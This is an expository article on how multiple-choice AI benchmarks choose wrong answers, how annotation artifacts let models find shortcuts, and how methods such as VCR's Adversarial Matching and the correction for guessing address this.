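# Plausible wrong answers and shortcuts in multiple-choice benchmarks

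## Wrong answers, shortcuts and what a multiple-choice test measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare AI models. In a multiple-choice benchmark, each item gives the model a question, often with a passage, image or video, and a short list of options. One option is right. Test designers call the others distractors and try to make them plausible, so that a model cannot find the right answer by eliminating absurd ones. A large benchmark may need hundreds of thousands of distractors, so designers often have a program choose them. Both people and programs tend to leave clues to the right answer, such as making it slightly longer or more fluent than the distractors. A model that picks up on these clues can score well without the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure.

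*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found multiple-choice items in 40.0% of them; 18.5% used nothing else. The format's main attraction is its grading. A program compares the chosen letter with the key, which *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed et al., 2026) points out is cheap and exact and needs no judge. Free text is much harder to grade. *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018), which introduced Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR), a set of 290,000 questions about film stills, explained that VCR uses multiple choice because the automatic metrics of the day often preferred incorrect machine-written text to correct human-written text.

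The usual score is accuracy, with one point for each right answer and none for a wrong one. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) notes that this rule cannot distinguish a lucky guess from knowledge. The score also depends heavily on the distractors, because they determine how much a model must know to pick the right letter.

### What a distractor does to a question

In an invented test item, a woman in a café puts her hand over her cup as the waiter comes round with the coffee pot, and the test-taker has to choose the reason. The right answer is "She does not want a refill."

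Suppose a program randomly picks the distractor "The ferry had already left." Ferries have nothing to do with the question, so a model can reject this without knowing anything about cafés, and the item tests whether the model can match topics. Matching topics doesn't rule out "She is checking whether the coffee is still hot." People do hold a hand over a cup to feel the heat, so to reject this option the model has to know what the gesture means when someone is about to pour.

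Now suppose the distractor is "She has had enough coffee." That answer is also right, but the key marks it wrong. A model with perfect understanding can only guess between the two. A model that beats chance on questions like this must be using something other than understanding, such as phrasing that the benchmark's keyed answers happen to share.

A good distractor therefore has to fit the question closely and still differ in meaning from the right answer. The VCR team built its method, Adversarial Matching, around exactly this tension. ("Adversarial" here means built to be hard for models.)

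Eltahir and colleagues measured how much the choice of wrong options affects scores. They took questions from MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions about images with ten options each, and put them in groups of three. Models had to match the three questions in each group to their answers from a single list of thirty options. In one version, the researchers replaced every wrong option with the right answer to a question from another group. Seven vision models averaged 39.5% on the ordinary ten-option questions and 79.8% with the unrelated options, even though a random guess was less likely to be right with thirty options. On QuALITY, a reading test with long passages, the same replacement raised five models from 75.8% to 84.2%.

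A real benchmark can contain both wrong options that are too implausible and options marked wrong that are actually correct. HellaSwag is a sentence-completion benchmark whose designers generated wrong endings by machine and filtered them against a classifier, a method called Adversarial Filtering. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label all 10,042 of HellaSwag's validation questions. The language model marked 85.1% of the questions as having utterly implausible wrong options and 8.0% as having more than one correct option.

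### Shortcuts, artifacts and construct validity

A shortcut is a pattern in the data that gives the right answer without the skill the test is meant to measure. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing because it had learned the shapes' positions and ignored the shapes themselves.

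More test pictures from the same source would not have exposed this, because they would have contained the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues describe a shortcut as something that works on the benchmark but fails when conditions change.

Some shortcuts come from real patterns in the world. Cows usually stand on grass, so a network can learn to label an image "cow" when it detects grass. An annotation artifact is a narrower kind of shortcut that exists only because of how people or programs wrote the test's right and wrong answers.

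Both kinds damage construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. The term comes from psychological testing, where researchers had to defend tests of things like personality that nobody can observe directly. Of the articles reviewed by Bean and colleagues, 53.4% offered some evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark. Low validity is easy to miss because the score is still exact and reproducible. The problem appears to be widespread in commonsense reasoning. In *Shortcutted Commonsense*, Branco, Branco and colleagues (2021) stress-tested several prominent benchmarks and judged most of them problematic, with models relying on incidental cues.

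### Two early cases

One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors." In the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to label whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. To build the dataset, crowd workers read photo captions and wrote one hypothesis for each that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true.

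Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the captions, it chose the correct label 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label.

The workers often contradicted a caption by denying it, which is quick, so words like "nobody", "no" and "never" were concentrated in the contradictions. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports 52 uses of "Nobody", all in contradictions; *HypoNLI* (2020) puts the share at 99.7%. "Sleeping" also signalled a contradiction, because the captions mostly describe people doing things they couldn't do asleep. The instructions may have introduced some of the cues. Their worked example of an entailed sentence was about animals outdoors, and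 both of those words became markers of entailment.

The 67% accuracy came from the combined effect of many small writing habits, including sentence length. "Nobody" is the famous example, but it contributed little. None of the five words that Gururangan and colleagues found most typical of SNLI contradictions occurs in more than 3.2% of them.

There is evidence that models that could see both sentences used these cues as well. Gururangan and colleagues split the test set into the items their classifier had labelled correctly and those it had missed. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. Some of that gap may exist only because the missed items are harder in themselves. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) gives more direct evidence. Its analysis removed words one at a time from the input of a model trained on full sentence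 pairs, and "nobody" was the most important word every time it appeared in a contradiction.

The fault lies in the SNLI collection as a whole, not in any single item. A hypothesis containing "nobody" can still contradict its caption. Replacing the crowd workers with a language model did not fix the problem. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers trained on SNLI hypotheses scored 82% and 88% on items written by GPT-4, compared with 64% and 72% on SNLI.

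The Story Cloze Task is closer to an ordinary multiple-choice test. The model is given the first four sentences of a short story and picks one of two endings. As precautions, the task's designers had the same person write both endings, required each ending to sound sensible when read alone, and checked that nine simple baseline methods scored near chance. Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, then trained a classifier only on the length of an ending and its sequences of words and characters. It picked the right ending 72.4% of the time without access to the story, compared with 50% by chance.

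People evidently write differently when asked for a wrong ending. The wrong endings were slightly shorter (8.47 words on average against 8.75) and had fewer pronouns and more negative words, such as "hates". Schwartz and colleagues scored 72.4% using style alone and 75.2%, a record at the time, after adding a language model that also used the story.

### Partial-input tests

Both discoveries came from the same procedure, the partial-input test, in which the tester gives a model only part of each item and checks how well it can still answer. The test's three main forms differ in what the tester removes.

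In the options-only form of the test, the model sees the options without the question, and its score is called the choices-only accuracy. The hypothesis-only classifiers for SNLI are similar. In a version of this test on HellaSwag, Chizhov and colleagues removed the question text, and on average about 68% of the models' predictions stayed the same. Many of the unchanged predictions were wrong, which is evidence against the models having simply memorised the answers.

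Another form keeps the question and the options but removes the image or passage. The two forms can give very different results on the same benchmark. On VCR, BERT, a text-only model, scored 27.7% when given only the answers, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. It scored 53.9% when it was also given the question, still without the image. Eltahir and colleagues gave three models the QuALITY questions without the passages. At least two of the three models answered correctly on 49.7% of the questions, compared with the 15.6% expected from guessing.

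The remaining form matters for reasoning monitors, systems that read another model's reasoning and judge whether it is sound, honest or safe. The tester shows the monitor the problem and the final answer but withholds the reasoning. If the monitor judges just as well without the reasoning, the test did not require reading it. The monitor may have solved the problem itself and checked the answer.

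A high score on partial input can come from statistical giveaways or from ordinary knowledge of the world, a distinction Poliak and colleagues make. Their hypothesis-only model correctly predicted that experts are sentient and that a campaign is not. Using such knowledge is reasonable, but the model still answered without the premise. A low score doesn't guarantee a good benchmark either. Hypothesis-only models did poorly on *Adversarial NLI* (2019), an inference benchmark built in rounds to be hard for models, but in the second and third rounds a strong model given both sentences did not do much better.

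### The correction for guessing

Raw partial-input scores mislead, because a model that knows nothing still gets some items right. Suppose a share s of the items carries a shortcut that the model can use, and that it gets all of those right. Suppose it guesses blindly among k options on the rest. Its expected accuracy p is then

p = s + (1 − s)/k

and solving for s gives

s = (kp − 1)/(k − 1).

With four options and an accuracy of 40%, s = (4 × 0.40 − 1)/3 = 0.20. Out of 100 items, the model answers 20 correctly by the shortcut and guesses on the other 80. A quarter of those guesses are right, which adds 20 correct answers for a total of 40.

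The formula is old, and schools used a version of it to score tests. *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* (Frary, 2025), a teaching text first published in 1988, gives that version as the number of right answers minus W/(C − 1), where W is the number of wrong answers and C is the number of choices. If no items are left blank, dividing this score by the number of items gives s. The chance-adjusted accuracy in *MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark on the audiovisual arts, is the same quantity calculated item by item, so that questions with different numbers of options can share one scale.

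Applied to the results above, the correction changes their order:

| Test | What the model saw | k | Accuracy p | Share s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCR | Answers only | 4 | 27.7% | 3.6% |
| VCR | Question and answers, no image | 4 | 53.9% | 38.5% |
| Story Cloze | Endings only | 2 | 72.4% | 44.8% |
| SNLI | Hypothesis only | 3 | 67.0% | 50.5% |

The Story Cloze score looks worse than the SNLI score until one allows for the fact that a coin would already reach 50%.

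The formula assumes that the remaining items are pure guesses. In *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring* (1974), Lord called the idea that people either know an answer or guess at random "usually totally implausible". Frary gives the example of someone who knows none of the answers to 15 four-option questions but can rule out one wrong option on each. This person can expect five right answers, which the formula converts to a score of 1⅔, or s = 11%.

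The 40% in the worked example could arise in the same way. A model that strikes out two options on 40% of the items and one option on the other 60%, then guesses, will score 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 40%. It has solved no item outright, but the formula still gives a share of 20%. A misleading cue lowers s. So s is best read as the share of items on which a complete shortcut would have produced the same score.

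Models seem to benefit from eliminating wrong options, and weaker models seem to benefit most. Eltahir and colleagues compared ordinary QuALITY questions with a version that pooled the options of five questions about the same passage, so ruling out a question's own distractors was no longer enough to find the answer. Accuracy fell by 3 points for the strongest model and 24 for the weakest. The models had the passage in both versions, so the experiment does not show how much they use elimination when part of the item is missing.

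One can check the assumption by looking at the errors, since blind guesses should spread evenly over the wrong options. *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (2026) describes a measure for classes of students that compares the entropy of their wrong answers (how evenly they spread) with the entropy of an even split. Using it on models would take many answers to each question, from different models or repeated runs. If the errors avoid one distractor, some test-takers are ruling it out. An even spread is weaker evidence of blind guessing, since test-takers who each rule out a different distractor would also produce it.

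## Choosing wrong answers by relevance and entailment scores

A benchmark designer can borrow wrong answers from other questions, since the right answer to one question is usually wrong for another. Lei, Yu and colleagues (2018) described problems with two ways of choosing which answers to borrow in *TVQA*, a dataset of questions about television clips. Borrowing the answers most similar to the right one tends to bring in paraphrases of it. Borrowing at random avoids this but mostly produces irrelevant options. The researchers paid workers to write the wrong answers instead.

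Adversarial Matching, the method used to create VCR's wrong answers, borrows them from other questions. One model scores how well a borrowed answer fits the question, and another scores how close it is in meaning to the right answer. The method then selects answers that fit the question well but differ in meaning from the right answer.

### Where VCR's questions came from

The VCR team took stills from film clips, ran an object detector on them and used a classifier to pick images that seemed likely to prompt good questions. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing site, saw each still with tags such as "person3" on the people and objects. They wrote one to three questions about it and, for each question, the right answer and a rationale, but no wrong answers. They earned 22 cents per set.

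The finished dataset covers about 110,000 images. Its answers average 7.5 words and its rationales 16, and almost all of them are unique. A method that borrows answers needs this variety because in a dataset full of one-word answers such as "red" or "yes", many borrowed answers would also be correct for the new question.

Each question yields two four-option problems. The model first chooses the answer and then, given the right answer, chooses the rationale. The team ran Adversarial Matching separately for answers and rationales. It first divided the data by film into 11 parts and took each question's wrong options only from the same part, so that training and test questions never shared an answer.

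### Why each answer is right a quarter of the time

The program uses every right answer as a distractor for three other questions, so each answer appears four times in the dataset and is correct once.

Without this rule, a program could use a vague answer such as "He is talking to someone" as a wrong answer hundreds of times, because it fits almost any question. A model would soon learn that vague answers are nearly always wrong. Under the rule, a vague answer is right 25% of the time, like every other answer. The same holds for answers grouped by length, negation or any other feature of the answer alone. The wrong answers are the right answers to other questions, so right and wrong answers have the same mix of writing styles.

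Story Cloze and SNLI had no such balance. Even VCR's balance applies only to each answer considered alone, so a model can still compare an answer with the question or with the other three options.

### The formula

For each question i and each candidate answer j, the program computes a weight:

W(i, j) = log P_rel(q_i, r_j) + λ log(1 − P_sim(r_i, r_j))

Here q_i is question i, r_i is its right answer, and r_j is the right answer to question j and a candidate distractor for question i. A higher weight means a better distractor.

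P_rel is the relevance score, the estimated probability that the candidate belongs to the question. The VCR team obtained it by fine-tuning BERT to distinguish questions paired with their real answers, which made up a quarter of the training cases, from questions paired with random answers. To score each of the 11 parts, the team trained BERT on the other ten, so that it could not rely on memorized pairs.

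BERT had no access to the images, so a high relevance score means only that the candidate reads like a reply to the question. The candidate may still be false for the picture, which is what the designers want from a distractor.

The similarity score, P_sim, comes from a different model, ESIM+ELMo, which estimates the probability that one sentence entails a second. The team trained it on SNLI and a related dataset, MultiNLI. The model still had trouble with paraphrases, so the team translated SNLI sentences into German and back and added the results as examples of entailment.

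Entailment has a direction, so the team ran the model both ways and kept the larger probability. Suppose the right answer is "She is waiting for her sister." This entails "She is waiting for someone", which is therefore also right. "She is waiting for her younger sister" entails the right answer. It might be false, but a test-taker who sees only the picture has no fair way to reject it. Both candidates would make bad distractors, even though each pair has entailment in only one direction. If the model gave 0.95 one way and 0.05 the other, averaging them would hide the high score by reducing it to 0.5, while taking the maximum would keep it at 0.95.

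The similarity score can miss a second correct answer, because two answers can both be true without either entailing the other. In the café example from the previous section, "She is about to leave" might explain the gesture as well as "She does not want a refill", but neither entails the other, so the formula could treat the first as an excellent distractor. The training data may also cause errors, since a model trained on SNLI may judge some pairs by giveaway words such as "nobody".

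The remaining symbol, λ, sets how much similarity counts against a candidate. Ranking candidates by W gives the same order as ranking them by P_rel × (1 − P_sim)^λ, which drops the logarithms and multiplies the relevance score by a discount for similarity. The discount almost disappears when λ is close to zero, but with a large λ, even moderate similarity greatly lowers a candidate's score.

### A worked example

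Here are three invented candidates for the café question, with invented scores. "She has had enough coffee" paraphrases the right answer (relevance 0.9, similarity 0.95). "She is checking whether the coffee is still hot" is a plausible wrong answer (relevance 0.6, similarity 0.3). "The ferry had already left" is off topic (relevance 0.05, similarity 0.01).

With natural logarithms, the paraphrase's weight at λ = 0.1 is ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.05 = −0.105 − 0.300, or about −0.40. The other weights follow in the same way:

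| Candidate | Relevance | Similarity | W at λ = 0.1 | W at λ = 1 | W at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She has had enough coffee. | 0.90 | 0.95 | **−0.40** | −3.10 | −30.06 |
| She is checking whether the coffee is still hot. | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.55 | **−0.87** | −4.08 |
| The ferry had already left. | 0.05 | 0.01 | −3.00 | −3.01 | **−3.10** |

Setting λ = 0.1 selects the paraphrase, which gives the question two right answers, while λ = 10 selects the ferry, which makes the question trivial. Any value between about 0.15 and 7.2, including λ = 1, selects the useful distractor.

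These values of λ are not comparable with the ones the VCR team used, because the right setting depends on how extreme the models' scores are. If the similarity model gave the paraphrase 0.9999999 instead of 0.95, the paraphrase's weight at λ = 0.1 would fall to about −1.7, and the rival would win at that setting too.

### Matching questions with answers

The example gives one question its highest-weight candidate. In the real method, each answer can go to only one question per round, so a question may not get its top candidate. The program uses maximum-weight bipartite matching to pair every question with exactly one answer so that the total weight is as high as possible.

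Suppose answers X and Y must be assigned as distractors to two questions, one each. For question 1, X has a weight of −0.2 and Y has −0.4. For question 2, X has −0.3 and Y has −2.0. Assigning question 1 its best distractor, X, leaves question 2 with a very poor one, for a total of −2.2. The matching instead assigns Y to question 1 and X to question 2, for a total of −0.7. Question 1 gets a slightly worse distractor, but question 2 gets a usable one.

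One round of matching gives each question one distractor and uses each answer once. The team ran three rounds, so every answer serves as a distractor three times.

Repeating the same calculation could give a question several distractors with the same meaning. If the first round had assigned "She is checking whether the coffee is still hot", a later one might add "She wants to know if her coffee has gone cold." A test-taker could then reject both without understanding the picture, since only one option can be right. To prevent this, the program updates the similarity term after each round, using the candidate's highest similarity to any option the question already has, including the right answer. This similarity penalty can never shrink between rounds, so later distractors on the whole score no better under the formula than earlier ones and may score worse.

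### Tags and pronouns

Borrowed answers keep their original tags. If an answer mentions person4 but the picture shows only three people, a model could reject it just by counting.

The program therefore rewrites the tags for each new question. It sometimes uses tags from the question and its right answer, and otherwise picks random ones from the picture. This can produce nonsense such as "person1 is kissing person1." The team accepted this because each answer gets new tags for every question it might be paired with, so some versions should make sense, and the relevance model should score those higher.

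Pronouns create a similar problem. If the right answer says "she" and the three distractors say "he", a model only has to work out the gender of the person in the question. The team sorted the right answers into female, male and neutral groups and borrowed distractors only from the same group. It also separated questions by type, such as "who" and "what". For rationales, it grouped questions and answers with similar wording.

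The groups also saved computing time. Each of the 11 parts holds about 26,000 questions, so scoring every question against every answer would take 676 million comparisons per part. Using groups of about 3,000 cuts this to roughly 78 million. However, the program cannot choose distractors from other groups, so it may miss the best one for a question.

### Setting λ with human answers

The VCR team set λ by testing people, because no calculation can determine where a hard distractor becomes a second right answer. The team built versions of the dataset with different values of λ and had crowd workers answer 100 questions from each. It then chose the values at which workers still scored roughly 90% while the relevance model did badly, which were λ = 0.1 for answers and λ = 0.01 for rationales.

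The lower value for rationales probably reflects their length. Two 16-word explanations seldom mean the same thing, so the program can give less weight to similarity. Raising λ would have made both tasks easier for people and machines.

The tuning was fairly coarse, since with 100 questions and a score near 90%, sampling error alone is about three percentage points either way. People still did well on the finished test, however. When the team gave 200 test questions to five workers each, the majority vote was right 91.0% of the time. That figure is an average, and nobody checked every distractor, so individual questions can still have two defensible answers.

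### What the balance achieved

*From Recognition to Cognition* compared VCR with four earlier video datasets to see whether the method had removed the clues in the answers. For each dataset, the team trained BERT on the answer options alone.

People had written the wrong answers for three of the four datasets. For TVQA, workers wrote one right and four wrong answers per question and were told to make the wrong ones false but relevant. For *MovieQA* (2015), which asks about film plots, annotators read a paragraph of a synopsis and wrote wrong answers based on it or on common sense. *DeepStory* (2017) introduced PororoQA, a set of questions about a children's cartoon, and human annotators wrote its wrong answers too.

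The fourth dataset, TGIF-QA, asks about animated GIFs. The table gives the results on validation data, with the share s from the correction for guessing in the previous section:

| Dataset | Source of wrong answers | Training questions | Chance | Answers only | Share s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVQA | People | 122,039 | 20% | 45.0% | 31.3% |
| MovieQA | People | 9,848 | 20% | 33.8% | 17.3% |
| PororoQA | People | 7,530 | 20% | 43.1% | 28.9% |
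| TGIF-QA | Program | 73,179 | 20% | 45.8% | 32.3% |
| VCR | Adversarial Matching | 212,923 | 25% | 27.6% | 3.5% |
| VCR, small training set | Adversarial Matching | 9,848 | 25% | 25.5% | 0.7% |

VCR's result is much closer to chance than the others, even though BERT had more training data for VCR in which to find a pattern. Accuracy on the rationales was similarly close to chance, at 26.3%.

Some of the clues in the older datasets show up in simple statistics. Right answers in TVQA average 5.2 words and wrong ones 4.6. For "why" questions the gap is wider, at 9.0 against 7.7. Lei and colleagues found that people scored 32.6% when given the TVQA questions and options without the clips or subtitles. BERT scored higher without seeing the questions. The two tests used different portions of the data, but BERT probably did better because it had trained on more than 100,000 examples of how the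 workers wrote right and wrong answers.

*From Recognition to Cognition* attributes the high answer-only scores to people writing the wrong answers. That explanation does not fit TGIF-QA, which has the highest score of all, because a program took its wrong answers from elsewhere in the dataset. Jang, Song and colleagues (2017) describe the method in *TGIF-QA*. The program picks four verbs that are as different from one another as possible, each less similar to the right answer's verb than half of the vocabulary is. It then uses a measure of sentence similarity to choose a phrase for each verb.

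So borrowing answers automatically does not by itself remove the clues. The fixed rate at which VCR reuses answers more plausibly explains its low score. The TGIF-QA procedure does not limit how often a phrase can serve as a distractor, so some phrases may be right far more often than others. No experiment in the comparison isolated the effect of the reuse rate, and the datasets also differ in subject and style.

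The small training set in the last row of the table was a control. MovieQA has only 9,848 training questions, so a low score could result from either a lack of clues in the dataset or too little data for BERT to learn them. The team retrained BERT on a random sample of VCR of the same size, this time showing it the questions as well as the answers. Its accuracy fell from 53.8% to 39.9%, compared with 35.4% on MovieQA. After correction for guessing, the last two figures are almost the same, at 19.9% and 19.3%. Much of MovieQA's apparent difficulty for text-only models may therefore be due to its small size.

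### Thresholds in place of a trade-off

VCR's formula can give a high score to a candidate that is too similar to the right answer if it is also very relevant, as happened with the paraphrase at λ = 0.1. A threshold prevents this by rejecting any candidate whose similarity exceeds a fixed limit.

In *Broaden the Vision*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) used thresholds to build GD-VCR, a geographically diverse version of VCR. It has 886 questions about 328 images, mostly from films and television series in Western, East Asian, South Asian and African countries. Annotators wrote the questions and right answers, and a program took the distractors from the right answers in VCR's development set.

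The program considers only candidates with a relevance score of at least 0.9. It compares each one with the right answer and any distractors it has already chosen, and adds up the similarity scores, replacing any score above 0.2 with a penalty of 10. It picks the candidate with the lowest total. Each of the three distractors comes from a different third of the pool, so the program cannot choose the same candidate twice.

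The penalty works as a strict limit as long as at least one relevant candidate stays under 0.2. In the café example none does, because the rival and the ferry both fail the relevance test and only the paraphrase is left. The program therefore picks the paraphrase despite its penalty of 10. This should seldom happen in a pool of many thousands of answers. More commonly, the program picks the least similar of the relevant candidates, where VCR's formula would often favour a closer and harder one.

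GD-VCR also has no fixed rate of reuse. Its right answers come from new annotators and its wrong answers from VCR's workers, so a model could in principle learn to tell the two groups of writers apart. Average answer length is almost identical in the two datasets, at about 7.7 words, which removes one obvious clue.

A text-only version of BERT scored 35.3% on GD-VCR, compared with 53.8% on VCR. This is weak evidence that the difference in sources does no harm, because GD-VCR is a test set. Models tested on it are normally trained on VCR, where the right and wrong answers have the same authors, so they have had no chance to learn what distinguishes GD-VCR's annotators. Testing a model trained on part of GD-VCR would be a better check.

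### Other changes to the recipe

The relevance model in VCR read only text, so a distractor could fit the question but mention a dog that wasn't in the picture. A model could reject it by recognising objects. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Bias Mitigation in Multiple-Choice Visual Question Answering and Beyond*, also scored how well each candidate matches the image. They used CLIP, a model that compares text with pictures, to score the candidate against each detected object, and added the highest score to the text relevance score. Wang, You and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding ME?*, instead started from machine-written distractors, removed those too close to the right answer, and kept the three most relevant to the picture.

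*Keep It in Mind* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a benchmark of 8,114 questions about first-person video. For most questions, a program collects answers to similar questions and rejects a candidate if either entailment probability is 0.7 or more, the same two-way test that VCR used. It also drops candidates with low relevance and avoids distractors that resemble one another. If too few remain, a language model writes more. Another language model rewrites distractors that differ too much in length from the right answer and leaves the right answer unchanged. This reduces the length clue, but the right and wrong answers no longer all come from the same source, so the benchmark needs other protection against differences in style. The team had GPT-5 try the questions without the video and replaced the options when it answered correctly.

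*PerCoR* (Alikhani, Bagherifard and colleagues, 2025) is a Persian sentence-completion test of 106,000 items whose distractors are the right endings of other items. Its formula adds up a candidate's weighted similarities to the opening of the sentence, to the right ending, and to the two combined. Closeness to the right ending thus raises a candidate's score, whereas VCR's formula lowers it. The program draws three distractors at random from the 20 best candidates. *PerCoR* differs most from VCR in how the researchers set the weights. They tried 30 combinations and kept the one on which GPT-4o-mini was least accurate.

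This search can select distractors that are also correct, because they lower a model's accuracy just as difficult wrong answers do. VCR's tuning on human answers was meant to prevent this. People scored 89% on a sample of the finished Persian test, so the problem was limited there.

The same researchers applied the method to HellaSwag and tested people on 200 questions from each version. People scored 90% on the original. When the distractors came from the ten best candidates, people scored 83% and two language models' scores fell by 14 to 16 points. On an easier version that skipped the three best candidates and drew from the next 20, people scored 89.5% and the models' scores fell by 5 to 7 points.

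Alikhani and colleagues take the models' larger losses as a sign that the models had relied on stylistic flaws in HellaSwag's machine-written endings. That may well be part of the explanation, but people recovered almost completely once the top three candidates were removed, which suggests that some of those candidates were good enough to count as right answers.

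## Why the chosen wrong answers can still be ruled out without reasoning

VCR's reuse rule makes each answer right in exactly one of the four questions where it appears, but it doesn't make the wrong answers fit a question as well as the right one. A worker wrote the right answer for that question while looking at its picture, whereas the three distractors began as answers to other questions about other pictures. A model can therefore score well by picking the option that best fits the question.

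### Why the right answer fits best

Ye and Kovashka (2021) give an example from VCR in *A Case Study of the Shortcut Effects in Visual Commonsense Reasoning*. The question asks what person1 thinks of person2's dress, and the right answer is that person1 thinks person2 looks stunning in it. The distractors are that she does not approve, that person2 is a girl and girls like makeup, and that person1 is annoyed at person2 for following her around a store. Only the right answer mentions a dress, so a program that counts words shared with the question would choose it without the picture.

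"Person1 thinks the dress is ugly" would have been a much better distractor. The matching program may not have had a similar answer to choose from, since it searched groups of about 3,000 answers and few of them were probably opinions about a dress.

The penalty on similarity to the right answer may also have made the distractors easier to rule out. The right answer repeats words from the question, so a distractor that repeats them too is penalized for resembling the right answer. The chosen distractors therefore tend to share fewer words with the question.

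This is worse when the similarity score reflects wording more than meaning. Wang and colleagues, who added picture matching to VCR's formula, give the example of a sentence about a barber at his counter while another man waits in the chair. Changing "man" to "woman" makes the sentence false for the picture and therefore an ideal distractor, but its similarity score is 0.921. A description of the same scene in different words scores only 0.635. A program that penalises high scores would reject the good distractor and keep the paraphrase, which is also a correct answer.

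VCR is probably less prone to this error, because its similarity model estimates entailment and should detect that the two barber sentences conflict. The penalty also has a small weight in VCR (λ = 0.1). A similarity of 0.5 lowers a candidate's score about as much as a 7% drop in relevance, so the penalty matters mainly when the estimated similarity is close to 1. The shortage of well-fitting answers may do as much harm as the penalty.

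BERT scored 27.6%, near chance, when it was given only the answers, but 53.8% on the same validation set when it was also given the questions. It had no picture in either case, so the extra 26 points came from how the questions and answers go together.

### How much of this is ordinary knowledge

Some of those points may come from legitimate knowledge of the world. *From Recognition to Cognition* gives the example that fire hydrants are usually red.

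One VCR question asks what person1 would do if she caught two other people whispering. The options are to look to her left, play with a book, look concerned and ask what was funny, or switch their seats. The last is correct, because person1 is a teacher. Even without the picture, common sense makes the first two unlikely, so a test-taker could guess between the other two. If every VCR question were like this, a sensible test-taker without the pictures would score 50%, slightly less than BERT.

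BERT scored 14 points less when the VCR team trained it on only a small sample of the questions, which is a hint in the other direction. Most of its general knowledge came from earlier training on other text, so the points it gained from the full training set could reflect patterns peculiar to VCR. But more examples would also help BERT learn how to use what it already knows. Testing people without the pictures would help to separate the two explanations. The VCR team's human score of 91.0% comes from people who could see them.

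Using world knowledge is fair in a test of general common sense, but VCR is meant to test *visual* common sense, and models can get much of their score without seeing the picture. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Do Vision-Language Transformers Exhibit Visual Commonsense?*, tested three models that combine pictures and text. The models scored 72.6% to 75.4% on VCR answers with the full input, and 58.8% to 60.5% without the picture.

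Removing the question and keeping the picture gave almost the same result, 56.4% to 60.6%. Common sense is a less plausible explanation here, since the models were not given the question. The likely explanation is that VCR's program chose distractors without using the pictures, so many distractors mention things that don't belong in the scene. Wang and colleagues had three annotators check 100 VCR items for words and short phrases unrelated to the question or picture. Distractors contained an average of 1.14 of these, compared with 0.18 for right answers.

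### Counting shared words

Two groups measured how often the right answer can be identified because it repeats parts of the question. Ye and Kovashka counted only person tags and found that the right answer shares the most tags with the question in 67.8% of VCR items.

Wang and colleagues counted every matching word and phrase of up to three words. The right answer had more matches than any distractor in 66.29% of items, a distractor had more than the right answer in 29.16%, and the remaining 4.55% were ties. Because each item has three distractors, the right answer would lead in only about 24% of items, and a distractor in about 72%, if overlap were unrelated to correctness.

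Without any training, a model could always pick the option with the most overlapping entities. Wang and colleagues report that this strategy scores 66.15%, which is equivalent to solving 55% of the items and guessing on the rest.

These figures warrant some caution. The trained BERT had access to the same words and still scored 12 points less than the counting rule. The VCR team had replaced person tags with names such as "Casey", but a model can match names as easily as tags. Wang and colleagues also report that, with the question and picture combined, right answers averaged 2.02 matches and wrong ones 1.8. Such a strong cue should probably produce a wider gap, although these averages don't count the same thing as the rule. On the other hand, their own text-only model, a version of UNITER, scored 67.2% with the question and options, about the same as the rule.

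The same team looked for the pattern in two other datasets. In VLEP, a model chooses which of two events is more likely to happen next in a video. The right event shared more words with the subtitles in 48.85% of items, and the wrong one did in 36.19%. Choosing the event that shares more words and guessing on ties would therefore score about 56%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

For SNLI-VE, which asks whether a picture supports a sentence, the corresponding figures are 69.77% and 45.40%. These add up to 115%, which is impossible under the team's definition because the right and wrong options cannot both have the most matches. The two percentages may describe separate groups of sentences, and they cannot be compared the way the VCR figures can.

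### Swapping tags and pronouns

Ye and Kovashka tested how much models use the overlap by rewriting the options in VCR's validation set and evaluating four models trained on the original wording.

They replaced person tags in the right answer with pronouns. In the distractors, they changed pronouns and other people's tags to the tag in the question. For example, one item asks where person2 is going. The right answer, "person2 is going into the store", became "He is going into the store", and the distractor "person1 is going to the bathroom" became "person2 is going to the bathroom." R2C, the VCR team's own model, answered correctly before the change but chose the bathroom distractor afterward.

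This rule applied to 16,154 questions about a single person, or 61% of the validation set. In a separate test, the researchers masked one word in every option, using a trained copy of the B2T2 model to find the word whose loss would do the most damage. They also tried the reverse, keeping only the three most important words of each option. The table gives the percentage of right answers:

| Model | Single-person questions | Same, tags and pronouns swapped | Full validation set | Same, one word masked | Same, three words kept |
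|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2C | 64.5 | 58.5 | 63.8 | 49.8 | 65.9 |
| HGL | 69.8 | 66.1 | 69.4 | 54.5 | 68.4 |
| TAB-VCR | 70.5 | 65.4 | 69.9 | 54.9 | 65.1 |
| B2T2 | 69.9 | 63.3 | 68.5 | 37.0 | 75.0 |

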